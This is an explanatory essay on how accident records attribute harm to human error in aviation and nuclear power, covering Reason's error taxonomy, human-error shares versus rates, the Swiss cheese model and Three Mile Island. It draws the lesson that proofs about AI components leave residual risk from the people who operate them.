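# Human error in accident records after automation matured, and what it implies for provably safe AI

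## Operators, accident records and proofs about components

"Human error" is the usual label for an accident in which the equipment worked and something a person did, or failed to do, led to the harm. The label is common in aviation, nuclear power and process industries such as oil refining and chemical manufacture. These industries spent decades making their equipment more reliable and automating routine control. As the equipment improved, investigators traced more of the remaining accidents to people and organizations.

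That history is relevant to provably safe AI, a proposal in AI safety to build AI systems so that mathematical proofs guarantee the behaviour of the whole system, or at least of its crucial parts. But a proof about one part covers nothing else, and people still decide what that part should do. If engineers have proved one part of a system correct, how much of the accident risk still comes from the people who use the system?

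Nobody can settle that by logic alone, because it depends on how often people make mistakes with equipment that works. The longest-running evidence on this comes from the accident records of older industries. Words like "error" and "cause" have specialized meanings in those records, and different ones in proofs.

### A pump with a proved controller

A factory might use a pump to push water through its pipes. A sensor measures the pressure, and a small computer called the controller adjusts the motor's speed to hold the pressure at a target that a worker types into a panel.

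That worker is the pump's operator, meaning a person who runs or supervises a technical system as part of an assigned job. Reason (1990), *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, lists pilots, train drivers, ships' crews and control-room staff as examples. "Authorized user" is a wider term for anyone who has permission to use a system and is acting within that permission, whether or not they use it well. A night guard who is allowed to turn the pressure down is an authorized user of the pump but not its operator.

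A specification is a written statement of what a component must do. The controller's might read: for any target *p\** between 0 and 10 bar, from 30 seconds after the operator enters it until the operator enters another, the pressure *p* stays within 0.2 bar of the target. In symbols,

|*p*(*t*) − *p\**| ≤ 0.2 for every *t* ≥ *t*₀ + 30 seconds,

where *t*₀ is the moment of entry. A component proof is a mathematical proof that one part of a system meets its specification under stated assumptions, here that the sensor reads true and the motor responds as the engineers modelled it.

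Proofs of this kind exist for software in daily use. One of the best known concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code always follows an abstract specification. The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use since then have revealed no functional defect in the verified code, though small defects have turned up in the unverified code around it. This is strong evidence that verified code behaves as proved. The project also acknowledges that its security theorems hold only when people set the system up correctly. They no longer apply if, for example, a developer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. The developers still test the verified code, partly to find out whether the specification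 matches what they meant.

Back at the pump, suppose the pipe bursts at 7 bar. The operator wants 5 and types 8. The controller brings the pressure to 8 bar within 30 seconds, the pipe bursts, and the specification has held throughout. The risk of a burst splits in two:

P(burst) = P(burst, and the controller broke its specification) + P(burst, and the controller met it).

The proof removes the first term, so far as its assumptions hold, and does not change the second. Residual risk is the risk that a given safeguard or proof cannot remove. It includes not only the operator's errors but also problems such as a corroded pipe or a manager's bad choice of target.

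Engineers can reduce this risk by writing a stricter specification. If the controller must refuse any target above 6 bar, the mistyped 8 does no harm. But if one branch of pipe is under repair and can take only 3 bar, an operator who enters 5 will still burst it.

People who must decide whether to run such a pump want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proof would support the part of the argument about the controller, but evidence about pipes and operators has to come from other sources.

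### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Reason became interested in error one afternoon in the early 1970s, when the cat began howling for food while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. Darby (2014) recounts this in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's memoir. Reason later defined an error as a planned sequence of actions or thoughts that misses its goal for reasons other than chance. Under this definition, a pedestrian hit by falling space debris while crossing the street has not made an error.

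"The Nature and Varieties of Human Error", a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, first sorts actions by what the person intended. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the action departed from the plan, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the action went to plan but missed the goal, the plan was at fault, and the error is a mistake.

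The cat food in the teapot was a slip, a failure in carrying out an action. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as going out to post a letter and leaving it on the hall table. Both tend to happen when people do familiar things in familiar places, because skill lets the mind wander. Their consequences depend mostly on the setting. In 1982 a Welsh bus driver took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people. The mental process behind his error was much the same as the one behind putting cat food in the teapot.

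A mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended, as when a cook doubles the ingredients of a cake and so doubles the baking time. Reason divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. In a rule-based mistake, a person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one, like a doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no ready rule and works out a wrong answer on the spot. Mistakes are harder to catch than slips. An operator who hits the wrong key may notice the wrong number on the display, but one who thinks that number is correct won't see a problem.

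A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, usually without intent to cause harm. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, Reason gives the example of walkers who wear a muddy track across a park because the paved path takes longer. He calls such corner-cutting a routine violation. Optimising violations, such as speeding, are for fun. Exceptional violations occur in rare or novel situations, sometimes despite training. For example, a pipeline inspector sees a colleague collapse in toxic fumes in a pit and jumps in after him, although he has learned to radio for help and stay out. Necessary violations result from the rules themselves. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together, but some couplings were so short that a shunter could join them only as the buffers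 met, so he had to break the rule to do the job.

Misuse, the use of a system to cause harm on purpose, is different from all of these. Reason draws the line at the outcome: people who commit violations mean to break the rule but do not mean the damage that sometimes follows, while saboteurs and terrorists do. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), likewise describes violations as rarely malicious and usually an attempt to get the job done efficiently. All five can happen at the pump:

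| At the panel | Kind |
|---|---|
| The operator means to type 5 and hits 8 | Slip |
| The operator means to lower the target before a pipe repair, takes a phone call and forgets | Lapse |
| The operator sets 8, wrongly believing that the pipe can take 10 | Mistake |
| The operator knows that the rules allow 6 at most, and sets 8 to fill a tank before the shift ends | Violation |
| The operator sets 8 in order to burst the pipe | Misuse |

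The controller meets its specification in every row, but the remedies differ. A prompt asking the operator to confirm 8 bar may catch a slip. A saboteur or an operator who is mistaken about the pipe will still press "yes". HSE advises better design to reduce slips and lapses, since training cannot eliminate them. It advises training in good procedures to reduce mistakes, and workable rules to reduce violations.

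The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. HSE warns that some errors are hard to place in a single category, and Reason acknowledges that ignoring a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation. Terms also vary between sources. HSE groups errors and violations under "human failure", Reason calls them "unsafe acts", and Darby's review calls violations another kind of error. Two organizations that count "human error" may therefore be counting different things.

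A real pump shows how hard it can be to say where an error lies. In July 2006 a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer was meant to receive the drug fluorouracil over four days from a portable infusion pump programmed by staff at a Canadian cancer centre. She received all of it in four hours and died 22 days later. *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007) reports that the rate entered was 28.8 millilitres an hour, exactly 24 times the correct rate of 1.2. Nurses had to calculate the rate at the bedside, dividing by days and then by hours, and check it against a pharmacy label that gave both an hourly rate and a 24-hour rate. A nurse who forgot to divide by 24 would therefore find the wrong answer printed on the label, which would seem to confirm it.

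In Reason's terms this looks like a mistake, since whoever entered 28.8 apparently believed it was the right rate. A proof that the pump delivers the rate on its display would not have prevented the death, because the pump did deliver that rate. The full investigation, ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), found 16 causal factors, none of which would have killed the patient alone, and recommended pumps that reject an excessive rate. A usability test at another cancer centre, with the same pump and label information, again ended with the same wrong rate in the pump. That result is strong evidence against blaming the death on one person's carelessness. The label is an example of what Reason (2000), in *Human error*, calls a latent condition, a weakness that goes unnoticed until other events expose it.

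### What an accident record is and who compiles it

An accident record is a written account that describes an accident and gives its compiler's judgement of why it happened. The fullest records come from investigation boards. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, must establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of every civil aviation accident, according to its chairwoman in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

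Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets the international pattern. It calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for the field, says a final report should contain the facts, including any conflicting evidence, followed by an analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The investigating state sends a draft to the other states involved, the airline and the manufacturer for comment. The sole aim is to prevent further accidents, and the manual says repeatedly that naming a cause does not assign fault.

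Other organizations compile accident records for different purposes. Regulators keep the reports that companies must file by law. Insurers keep claims files to settle who pays, so they have little reason to keep investigating once liability is clear. Industry bodies pool reports from their members and depend on what those members send. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, for example, runs a network through which power companies share accounts of significant events.

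ICAO notes that some countries use report forms with tick boxes so that statistical programmes can extract the entries. A figure for human error across thousands of accidents is usually based on entries like these, which reduce a long narrative to a few codes.

### Probable cause and contributing factor

ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those without which the accident would have been less likely or its consequences less severe. The definitions overlap a good deal. The mistyped 8 fits both, because it led to the burst pipe and made a burst more likely. A panel that accepts any number without a warning clearly fits the second, but investigators could disagree about whether it fits the first. ICAO lets states use either term or both.

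ICAO and the NTSB use the word "probable" differently. In ICAO's manual it expresses confidence, and an investigator who is certain should leave it out. In NTSB reports, "probable cause" is the title of the board's main finding, and contributing factors are listed after it.

People had a part in two accidents that the NTSB investigated, but a researcher who tallied only probable causes would file one under equipment and the other under human error. In the first, a helicopter lost a main rotor blade in flight. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a rod that had come loose because its threads were badly worn, and listed incorrect maintenance procedures as contributing. In the second, a tug pushed one parked airliner into another. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to communicate between the tug driver and the wing walker, who guides the tug on foot. It listed lightning as contributing,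 because the lightning had led the ground crew to work without headsets.

The choice can also determine which people appear in the main finding. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, observes that the NTSB has often limited its probable causes to the acts just before the accident and listed institutional failures as contributing factors. The board's finding on the collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, was broader. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes weaknesses in airspace design and oversight that long predated the crash. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, the probable cause included the regulator's placement of a helicopter route near the runway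 and the tower staff's loss of situational awareness under heavy workload.

The international federation of airline pilots' associations, IFALPA, wants accident reports to stop using the word "cause". Its *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that the paragraph under that heading is often the only one the media read, and that it reduces a complicated event to someone's avoidable mistake. Investigators in countries including Australia, Brazil and New Zealand already do without the word. Pilots have an interest in the change, since they are often the ones named, but ICAO's manual gives their argument some support. It prints two lists of causes for the same landing accident on a wet runway. One refers to the crew's "mismanagement" of airspeed. The other, which the manual prefers, states that the aircraft crossed the runway threshold 16 knots above its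 reference landing speed. Someone coding accidents for a database could easily enter the first as human error and hesitate over the second.

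## Share and rate of human error in the aviation record

Figures for human error in aviation are nearly always shares, meaning the fraction of recorded accidents that compilers attribute to human error. A rate is the number of such accidents per unit of activity, such as per million flights. The share can rise while the rate falls, so a rising share does not by itself mean that people have become more dangerous.

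Suppose that every accident has exactly one cause, either a person or a machine. Let *h* be the number of human-caused accidents per million flights and *m* the number of machine-caused ones. Then

human share = *h* / (*h* + *m*).

A hypothetical airline industry starts with 2 human-caused and 8 machine-caused accidents per million flights. Over several decades, engineers make the aircraft far more reliable and training improves. The rate of human-caused accidents falls to 0.4 per million flights, and the rate of machine-caused accidents falls to 0.1.

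| | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused accidents per million flights | 2 | 0.4 | 5 times lower |
| Machine-caused accidents per million flights | 8 | 0.1 | 80 times lower |
| All accidents per million flights | 10 | 0.5 | 20 times lower |
| Human share | 20% | 80% | 4 times higher |

Human error's share of accidents has quadrupled, even though the risk of a human-error accident per flight has fallen to a fifth of what it was. The share rose because the risk from machine failure fell even faster.

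The shares alone don't show how the rates changed. The human share divided by the machine share equals *h*/*m*. In any industry where the shares flip from 20–80 to 80–20, this ratio rises sixteenfold, from 1/4 to 4, whatever happened to the individual rates. The shares would have flipped the same way if the rate of human-caused accidents had risen from 2 to 8 and the rate of machine-caused accidents had fallen from 8 to 2. Flying would then be no safer than before, and people would be causing four times as many accidents per flight.

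Raw counts can also be misleading. If the invented industry operates ten times as many flights in the late period as in the early one, it has twice as many human-caused accidents a year, even though each flight is safer.

The share is still useful for deciding what to work on next. In the late period, a perfect aircraft would prevent only 0.1 of the 0.5 accidents per million flights, and the other 0.4 would remain whether people had been getting better or worse.

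### Accidents with more than one cause

Accidents often do not fit a single category. In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 20 feet of its cabin roof in flight, and a flight attendant died. The structure failed, but the NTSB also cited human factors as a contributing cause (Escobar, 2001, *Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA)*). A compiler could fairly count the accident as both structural failure and human error.

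Suppose that out of ten accidents, three involve only human error, two involve only equipment failure, and five involve both. Human error is then a factor in 80% of the accidents and equipment failure in 70%. The shares add up to 150% because the five accidents involving both are counted twice.

Compilers who want the shares to total 100% can assign each accident a single primary cause. The human share of the same ten accidents then ranges from 30% to 80%, depending on how they classify the five mixed cases. If they instead count each mixed case as half human and half machine, the human share is 55%.

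Holloway and Johnson's *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days* describes a form that a committee of the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) drew up in 1928, on which investigators gave each cause of an accident a percentage. In the committee's worked example, a seaplane's engine stops at 200 feet because a cracked gear tooth has broken off. The pilot starts to land in the open sea, changes his mind, turns towards a bay, stalls and spins into the ground, and his passenger dies. The committee attributed 40% of the accident to the pilot's poor technique, 35% to his poor judgement and 25% to the engine's ignition system.

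The committee acknowledged that its division between people and equipment was "more or less arbitrary", since every defect in an aircraft results from someone's error in operation, inspection, maintenance, manufacture or design. It counted only the errors of people operating the aircraft as human error. If it had also counted errors made in the factory, it would have called the accident 100% human, because the gear tooth had cracked due to faulty manufacturing. Holloway and Johnson note that modern investigators no longer assign percentages, because there may be no objective way to rank a pilot's error against a manager's or an engineer's.

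A factor's share of accidents can be several times larger when it is counted as a contributing factor rather than a primary cause. The Flight Safety Foundation (2002) reported that, in Boeing's studies, maintenance was a primary cause of 3% of hull losses (accidents in which the aircraft is a total loss) and a contributing factor in about 10%.

### The claim that machine and human causes changed places

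In an article about a Boeing procedure for investigating maintenance errors, Escobar repeats a common claim that mechanical failure accounted for 80% of accidents in the early days of aviation and human error for 20%, and that today the figures are reversed. Boeing's magazine, *AERO*, printed the same claim in 2007. Escobar cites no source for the numbers and does not say when the early days ended. Both pairs of figures add up to 100%, so the claim omits weather and accidents with mixed causes.

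The claim also circulates as a chart. *Accident Rates*, by the pilot Albright, reproduces one from a 1992 US government handbook on crew resource management (training in communication and teamwork for flight crews) and credits the finding to an ICAO study. Albright accepts that the human share rose but rejects the conclusion that pilots are letting everyone else down. Albright thinks pilots now cause fewer accidents than they used to, despite many more flights, and that mechanical accidents have fallen further. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, although Albright gives no separate rates for the two kinds of accident.

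The share of accidents caused by machine failure in the first 25 years of powered flight would be hard to establish. Any calculation would have to start from the reports of organizations that classified accidents in different ways. NACA's committee began its work because these differences made it difficult to draw correct conclusions from the reports.

Better data exist for the jet age. In *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992), Weener, then a chief engineer at Boeing, set out the primary causes of hull losses in the worldwide commercial jet fleet from 1959 to 1990. Investigating authorities had named the flight crew as the primary cause in 70% to 77% of the accidents, and this share had stayed fairly constant for 30 years. If human causes did overtake machine causes, they had done so before jet airliners became common.

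Jet travel became much safer over those 30 years, and by the end the hull-loss rate had levelled off at about 1.5 per million flights. Since the crew's share of accidents held steady while the total rate fell, crew-caused accidents must have fallen about as fast as all the others. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers fixed the machines while pilots went on making as many fatal errors as before.

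Weener questioned the crew figure itself. The crew is the last link in the chain of events, and authorities usually name it as the primary cause when they judge that it should have prevented the accident, even if maintenance, weather or air traffic control contributed.

The 80% in the popular claim may also include errors by people other than the crew. The National Academies' *Human Factors* counts errors by mechanics, air traffic controllers and others who directly affect flight safety as human error. It makes the weaker claim that human errors contribute to more aircraft accidents and incidents than any other single factor.

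### Two counts of American accidents

Two research groups have made their own counts from the NTSB's files. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) starts from the usual estimate that 60% to 80% of aviation accidents are due, at least in part, to human error. The qualification "at least in part" is easy to omit, as in *Internal and external risk factors analysis on pilot precondition in Indonesia*, which gives the figure as 70% to 80% without it.

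Shappell and colleagues examined US commercial accidents from 1990 to 2002 that had a final report and a known cause, excluding sabotage, suicide and other crimes. Of these 1,516 accidents, 1,020 (about two-thirds) involved an error by aircrew or supervisors.

Six flight instructors then classified the errors using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme based on Reason's work. Each had about 16 hours of training in it. At least two of them rated each accident independently, and they agreed more than 85% of the time. They could classify only the causes and contributing factors that the NTSB had named, so the count excludes any mistakes the investigators missed or left out.

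Skill-based errors, which include slips, lapses and poor handling of the aircraft, appeared in 56.5% of the 1,020 accidents. Decision errors, which roughly match Reason's category of mistakes, appeared in 36.7%, violations in 23.1%, and errors of perception, such as misjudging height at night, in 6.5%. The total exceeds 100% because one accident can involve several of these. Weather, darkness and other features of the physical environment contributed to 58% of the accidents. The journal version, *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2007), reports the same general pattern and attributes most causes to aircrew and the environment, and far fewer to supervisors or organizations.

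This total counts violations as human error, so it is broader than Reason's definition of error. On commuter and air-taxi flights, violations were especially common in accidents at night or in poor weather. In nearly a third of the violations under those conditions, a pilot flying by sight deliberately continued into cloud or poor visibility.

Two-thirds is not far below the commonly cited 80%, but 839 of the 1,020 accidents involved commuter or air-taxi aircraft and only 181 involved airlines. The share did not rise over time, peaking at 82% in 1993 and ending at 60% in 2002. Between 1990 and 2002, the yearly number of accidents with aircrew or supervisory error fell from 90 to 55, while the number without such error fell only from 44 to 37. Shappell and colleagues did not divide these counts by the number of flights.

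*Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) covers domestic flights by US airlines from 1983 to 2002. The NTSB recorded 604 accidents in that period, and the study analysed 558 of them, excluding most of the rest because information was missing. One experienced commercial pilot read every report and coded the pilot errors, which kept the coding consistent across the 20 years. The study calculated rates per flight rather than per hour in the air, because aircraft spend most of their hours at high altitude, where mishaps are less common.

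They prefer "mishap" because many of the events were not crashes. The NTSB's definition of an accident also covers a passenger seriously hurt in turbulence or a ramp worker struck by jet blast. The rates below are per 10 million flights.

| | 1983–87 | 1988–92 | 1993–97 | 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishaps with pilot error | 14.2 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Mishaps without pilot error | 19.8 | 17.9 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
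| All mishaps | 34.0 | 28.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Pilot-error share | 42% | 36% | 31% | 25% |

The rate of mishaps with pilot error fell by 40%, and their share of all mishaps fell by the same proportion because the overall rate hardly changed. Baker and colleagues warn that when researchers look only at proportions, a decrease in one component forces an increase somewhere else. An increase in one component can also lower another's share, and a rise in other mishaps caused the smaller part of the fall in the pilots' share. If the rate of other mishaps had stayed at 19.8, the pilots' share would still have dropped from 42% to 30%.

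Pilots improved most in their decisions. Mishaps involving a poor decision fell from 6.2 to 1.8 per 10 million flights, and those involving a poor decision about weather fell from 4.6 to 1.1. Mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell from 2.8 to 0.9. In one of these, the captain ignored a copilot who twice urged him to break off an unstable approach, and landed hard. Mishaps involving carelessness showed no trend. In one, a captain skipped the hydraulics check on the landing checklist and so landed a DC-9 with its wheels up. Mishaps involving poor handling of the aircraft, such as a bad response to a bounced landing, showed no trend either.

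Baker and colleagues think better cockpit displays and training in crew resource management probably explain much of the improvement. Better weather does not explain much of it, since the proportion of mishaps in which weather was a factor fell by only 17%. But their comparison of time periods cannot separate the effect of new displays from that of new training.

Meanwhile, mishaps on the ground became more common. The rate rose from 2.5 to 6.0 per 10 million flights for aircraft standing still, and from zero to 3.1 for aircraft being pushed back from the gate. Pilot error contributed to only about a tenth of these mishaps. Baker and colleagues point out that this does not rule out errors by other people, and they suspect that ground staff and air traffic controllers played a larger part as airports grew more crowded.

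### How far the counts contradict the claim

If "human error" means pilot error, Baker's figures for American airlines contradict the popular claim of 80%. Pilots contributed to 32% of mishaps between 1983 and 2002, and their share fell over that period.

The other half of the claim is more accurate. Mechanical failure had a part in 21% of the mishaps, close to the popular 20%, with no significant trend. The remaining 79% should not all be attributed to people. Bad weather played a role in 47% of the mishaps and clear-air turbulence in 25%, and the popular claim leaves out both.

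Weener's 70% to 77% can still be right, because hull losses are a different set of accidents. Two-thirds of them happen during take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing. In Baker's data, pilot error contributed to 64% of landing mishaps and 44% of take-off mishaps, but only 19% of mishaps in cruise. The share involving pilot error will therefore be smaller in a count that includes turbulence injuries and collisions at the gate than in a count of hull losses. Over Baker's 20 years the mix also shifted towards less deadly mishaps, and the proportion that killed the captain fell from 11.8% to 1.6%.

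The number of accidents attributed to human error also depends on how coders define error. For 1993 to 2002, Shappell's table lists 153 airline accidents with aircrew or supervisory error, while Baker's lists 94 with pilot error. Supervisory error explains little of the gap, since unsafe supervision appears in at most 18 of Shappell's 181 airline accidents over the full 13 years. The reports Baker excluded may explain some of it. The rest probably comes from differences in what the two groups counted as an error.

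None of this shows what happened before 1959, and Baker's count leaves out mistakes by mechanics, ground staff and controllers. A broad enough definition of human error could bring the modern share back up towards 80%, and NACA's committee understood in 1928 that the share depends on the definition. But that broader definition would also raise the share for the early days, when mechanics and designers made mistakes too, so the reversal would be smaller.

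### Recent figures for jet airlines

The latest worldwide figures, from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), show 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about 1.1 per million. Ten of the 36 were tail strikes without injuries, in which the rear of the aircraft scraped the runway on landing.

Three of the accidents were fatal, or about one for every 11 million departures, and they killed 83 people. One was the collision near Washington in January. In October a cargo aircraft veered off the runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle, and in November the left engine of a UPS freighter separated from the wing during take-off from Louisville. Boeing's count excludes Air India Flight 171, the year's deadliest airline crash, because its cause was still classed as unknown when the summary appeared.

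Accident rates have fallen over the long term. Between the decade ending in 2015 and the one ending in 2025, the rate of all accidents fell by 35% and the rate of fatal accidents by 60%, while departures rose by 22%. There were six hull losses in 2025, or about 0.2 per million departures, compared with the 1.5 per million that Weener reported for the years up to 1990.

These rates cover only commercial jets weighing more than 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes), excluding those built in Russia, other former Soviet states or China. Baker's study also excludes private flying, so its 25% does not show how often private pilots are at fault. Accident rates differ even among commercial operators. In the decade before 1997, US scheduled commuter flights had 57 accidents per 10 million flights, compared with 35 for the airlines. Boeing's rates are not directly comparable with Baker's because Boeing excludes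 non-fatal turbulence injuries.

A joint government and industry group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, gives each fatal accident in Boeing's summary one principal category. There were 31 from 2016 to 2025:

| Principal category | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 6 |
| Running off the runway, landing short of it or touching down abnormally | 6 |
| Aircraft, vehicle or person in the way on a runway | 3 |
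| Failure of a system or component other than an engine | 3 |
| Engine failure | 2 |
| Ground handling | 2 |
| Nine other categories with one accident each | 9 |

Only five of the 31, or 16%, count as failures of an engine or another system. The other 84% does not establish the popular claim about human error, because the categories describe what happened to the aircraft, not why. A loss of control, for example, can begin with a faulty sensor or a pilot's mistake. The nine single accidents include a bird strike, an icing accident, a turbulence encounter and the collision near Washington, which had causes well beyond the two crews. Only one of the nine involved a crew flying a working aircraft into the ground, which was far more common before terrain warning systems.

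Weener's 1992 article charted the primary causes of accidents, including the flight crew. Boeing's 2026 summary has no such chart, so it cannot be used to update the 70% to 77% figure.

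## Latent conditions and the nuclear record

Baker's count of airline mishaps left out the errors of designers, mechanics and managers, which may do no harm for years. The nuclear industry has tried to count these errors as well. In one set of its reports from the 1980s, human error accounts for 8% to 92% of the causes, depending on whose errors a reader includes.

### Active errors and latent conditions

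An active error, usually made by an operator, has immediate bad effects. A latent condition, like the pharmacy label in the Canadian infusion-pump case, remains unnoticed until something else goes wrong. A pump operator who types 8 instead of 5 makes an active error, and the panel that accepts any number is a latent condition that may have been on the wall for ten years.

Reason originally wrote of latent "failures" and "errors", but he switched to "conditions" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, according to *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's (2020) history of his accident models. Wreathall pointed out that a decision can create a weakness without being an error. For example, a manager may sensibly trim the training budget in a lean year, and the operators may still be unprepared for a rare emergency.

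Reason compared latent conditions to germs that a body carries without falling ill. The more of them an organization carries, the more likely it is that some local event will combine with them to cause an accident. He thought senior people had the most opportunity to create them. He concluded that inspectors can look for latent conditions in advance, even though nobody can foresee every slip or odd circumstance that might set off an accident. He admitted that the comparison was still vague, and that it would be of little use if people could recognize latent conditions only after an accident.

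One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. But the crew was overworked and short-staffed, and managers were pressing it to keep to a tight schedule at Dover.

### The Swiss cheese model

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an organization places several defences between a hazard, such as the heat in a reactor, and whatever it could harm. These might include an automatic shutdown system, an alarm and a trained crew. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. Active errors open holes for a short time, while latent conditions can leave them open for years. Usually, when a hazard gets through one slice, the next one stops it, but an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

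The appeal of many slices is easy to see in numbers. If three defences each fail once in 100 demands, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

The model took more than a decade to reach this form. Reason and Wreathall drew the first version on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall sketched a row of overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. In the version Reason published in 1990, the planes ran from senior decision-makers through line management and working conditions to the work itself, with the defences last, so the picture showed a bad decision at the top passing down through the levels. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, came up with the cheese. Reason used it in 2000 to simplify the model for a medical journal, and this is the drawing most people know.

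Larouzee and Le Coze also collect objections to the model. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, regards it as a 1930s theory of falling dominoes with new names, and points out that it assumes the barriers are independent. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, thinks it encourages people to perfect each part and neglect how the parts work together. Others find it too vague to use because it gives investigators no way to decide what counts as a hole. In 2005, Perneger tested health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only about half read its arrow as the path to an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

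Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics have attacked the 2000 drawing and ignored the others. One version from 1993 has a separate path by which management decisions weaken the defences directly, because Reason had read accident reports in which disasters happened without any active error. They also value the Swiss cheese picture because engineers, managers and regulators can all discuss it, even if they interpret it differently. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't answer Leveson's point about independence. If one tired maintenance team services all three defences, the figure of one in a million is wrong, perhaps by a lot.

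Reason himself had doubts, writing in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. In 2006 he and his colleagues acknowledged that no experiment could refute the model, and said they had never intended it as a scientific model of that sort. His later book *The Human Contribution* covers "heroic recoveries" as well as unsafe acts. The aviation safety magazine AeroSafety World took the headline of its 2009 review, *Personal Qualities Make the 'System' Work*, from the material on recoveries.

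### Three Mile Island

The accident that did most to start this line of research began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The main pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed on each of their two lines, so the water could not get through. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to find the problem and open the valves.

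Meanwhile the pressure in the reactor had risen, and a relief valve had opened to release some of it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve was shut.

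About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps that inject water into the reactor. The operators then cut the flow back sharply because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and their training had taught them not to let the tank fill up. Normally a high level meant plenty of water in the reactor, but with a leak at the top of the tank, the level could rise while the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and much of the reactor's core melted.

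In Reason's terms, cutting the flow was a rule-based mistake, because the operators applied a normally good rule where it did not hold. The President's Commission did not accept that operator error explained the accident, though other investigations had called it the fundamental cause and the Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It found that deficient training had left them unprepared. It also criticized how the utility ran the control room. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit there, and inspectors found many instruments out of calibration.

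The same accident had nearly happened before. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also lost its feedwater and had a relief valve stick open. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His crew also cut back water injection. The reactor suffered no serious damage because it was running at only 9% of full power and the crew worked out after about 20 minutes that the valve was open and shut off the leak.

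Two engineers at the manufacturer saw the danger. On 1 November 1977, Joe Kelly wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn its customers. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that the department in charge of training and procedures dismissed his suggestion, and one of its staff replied that the operators at Davis-Besse had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, who ran the analysis of emergency cooling systems, wrote a second memo on 9 February 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*. He warned that operators might stop the injection after the first stage of a leak, and insisted that full flow continue until it could carry away all the reactor's heat. Devanney is openly scornful of the managers, and warnings always look clearer after an accident, but Dunn described what the operators at Three Mile Island would do 13 months later. The company had not passed his warning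 on to them.

| What happened | Kind |
|---|---|
| Engineers gave the relief valve a light that showed the signal, not the valve's position | Latent |
| Instructors taught operators to keep the pressurizer from filling, without preparing them for this kind of leak | Latent |
| The manufacturer did not pass on Kelly's and Dunn's warnings | Latent |
| Someone left both emergency feedwater valves closed | Latent |
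| Someone hung a tag over one of the valve lights | Latent |
| The relief valve stuck open | Equipment failure |
| The operators missed the other valve light for eight minutes | Active |
| The operators cut the flow of cooling water | Active |

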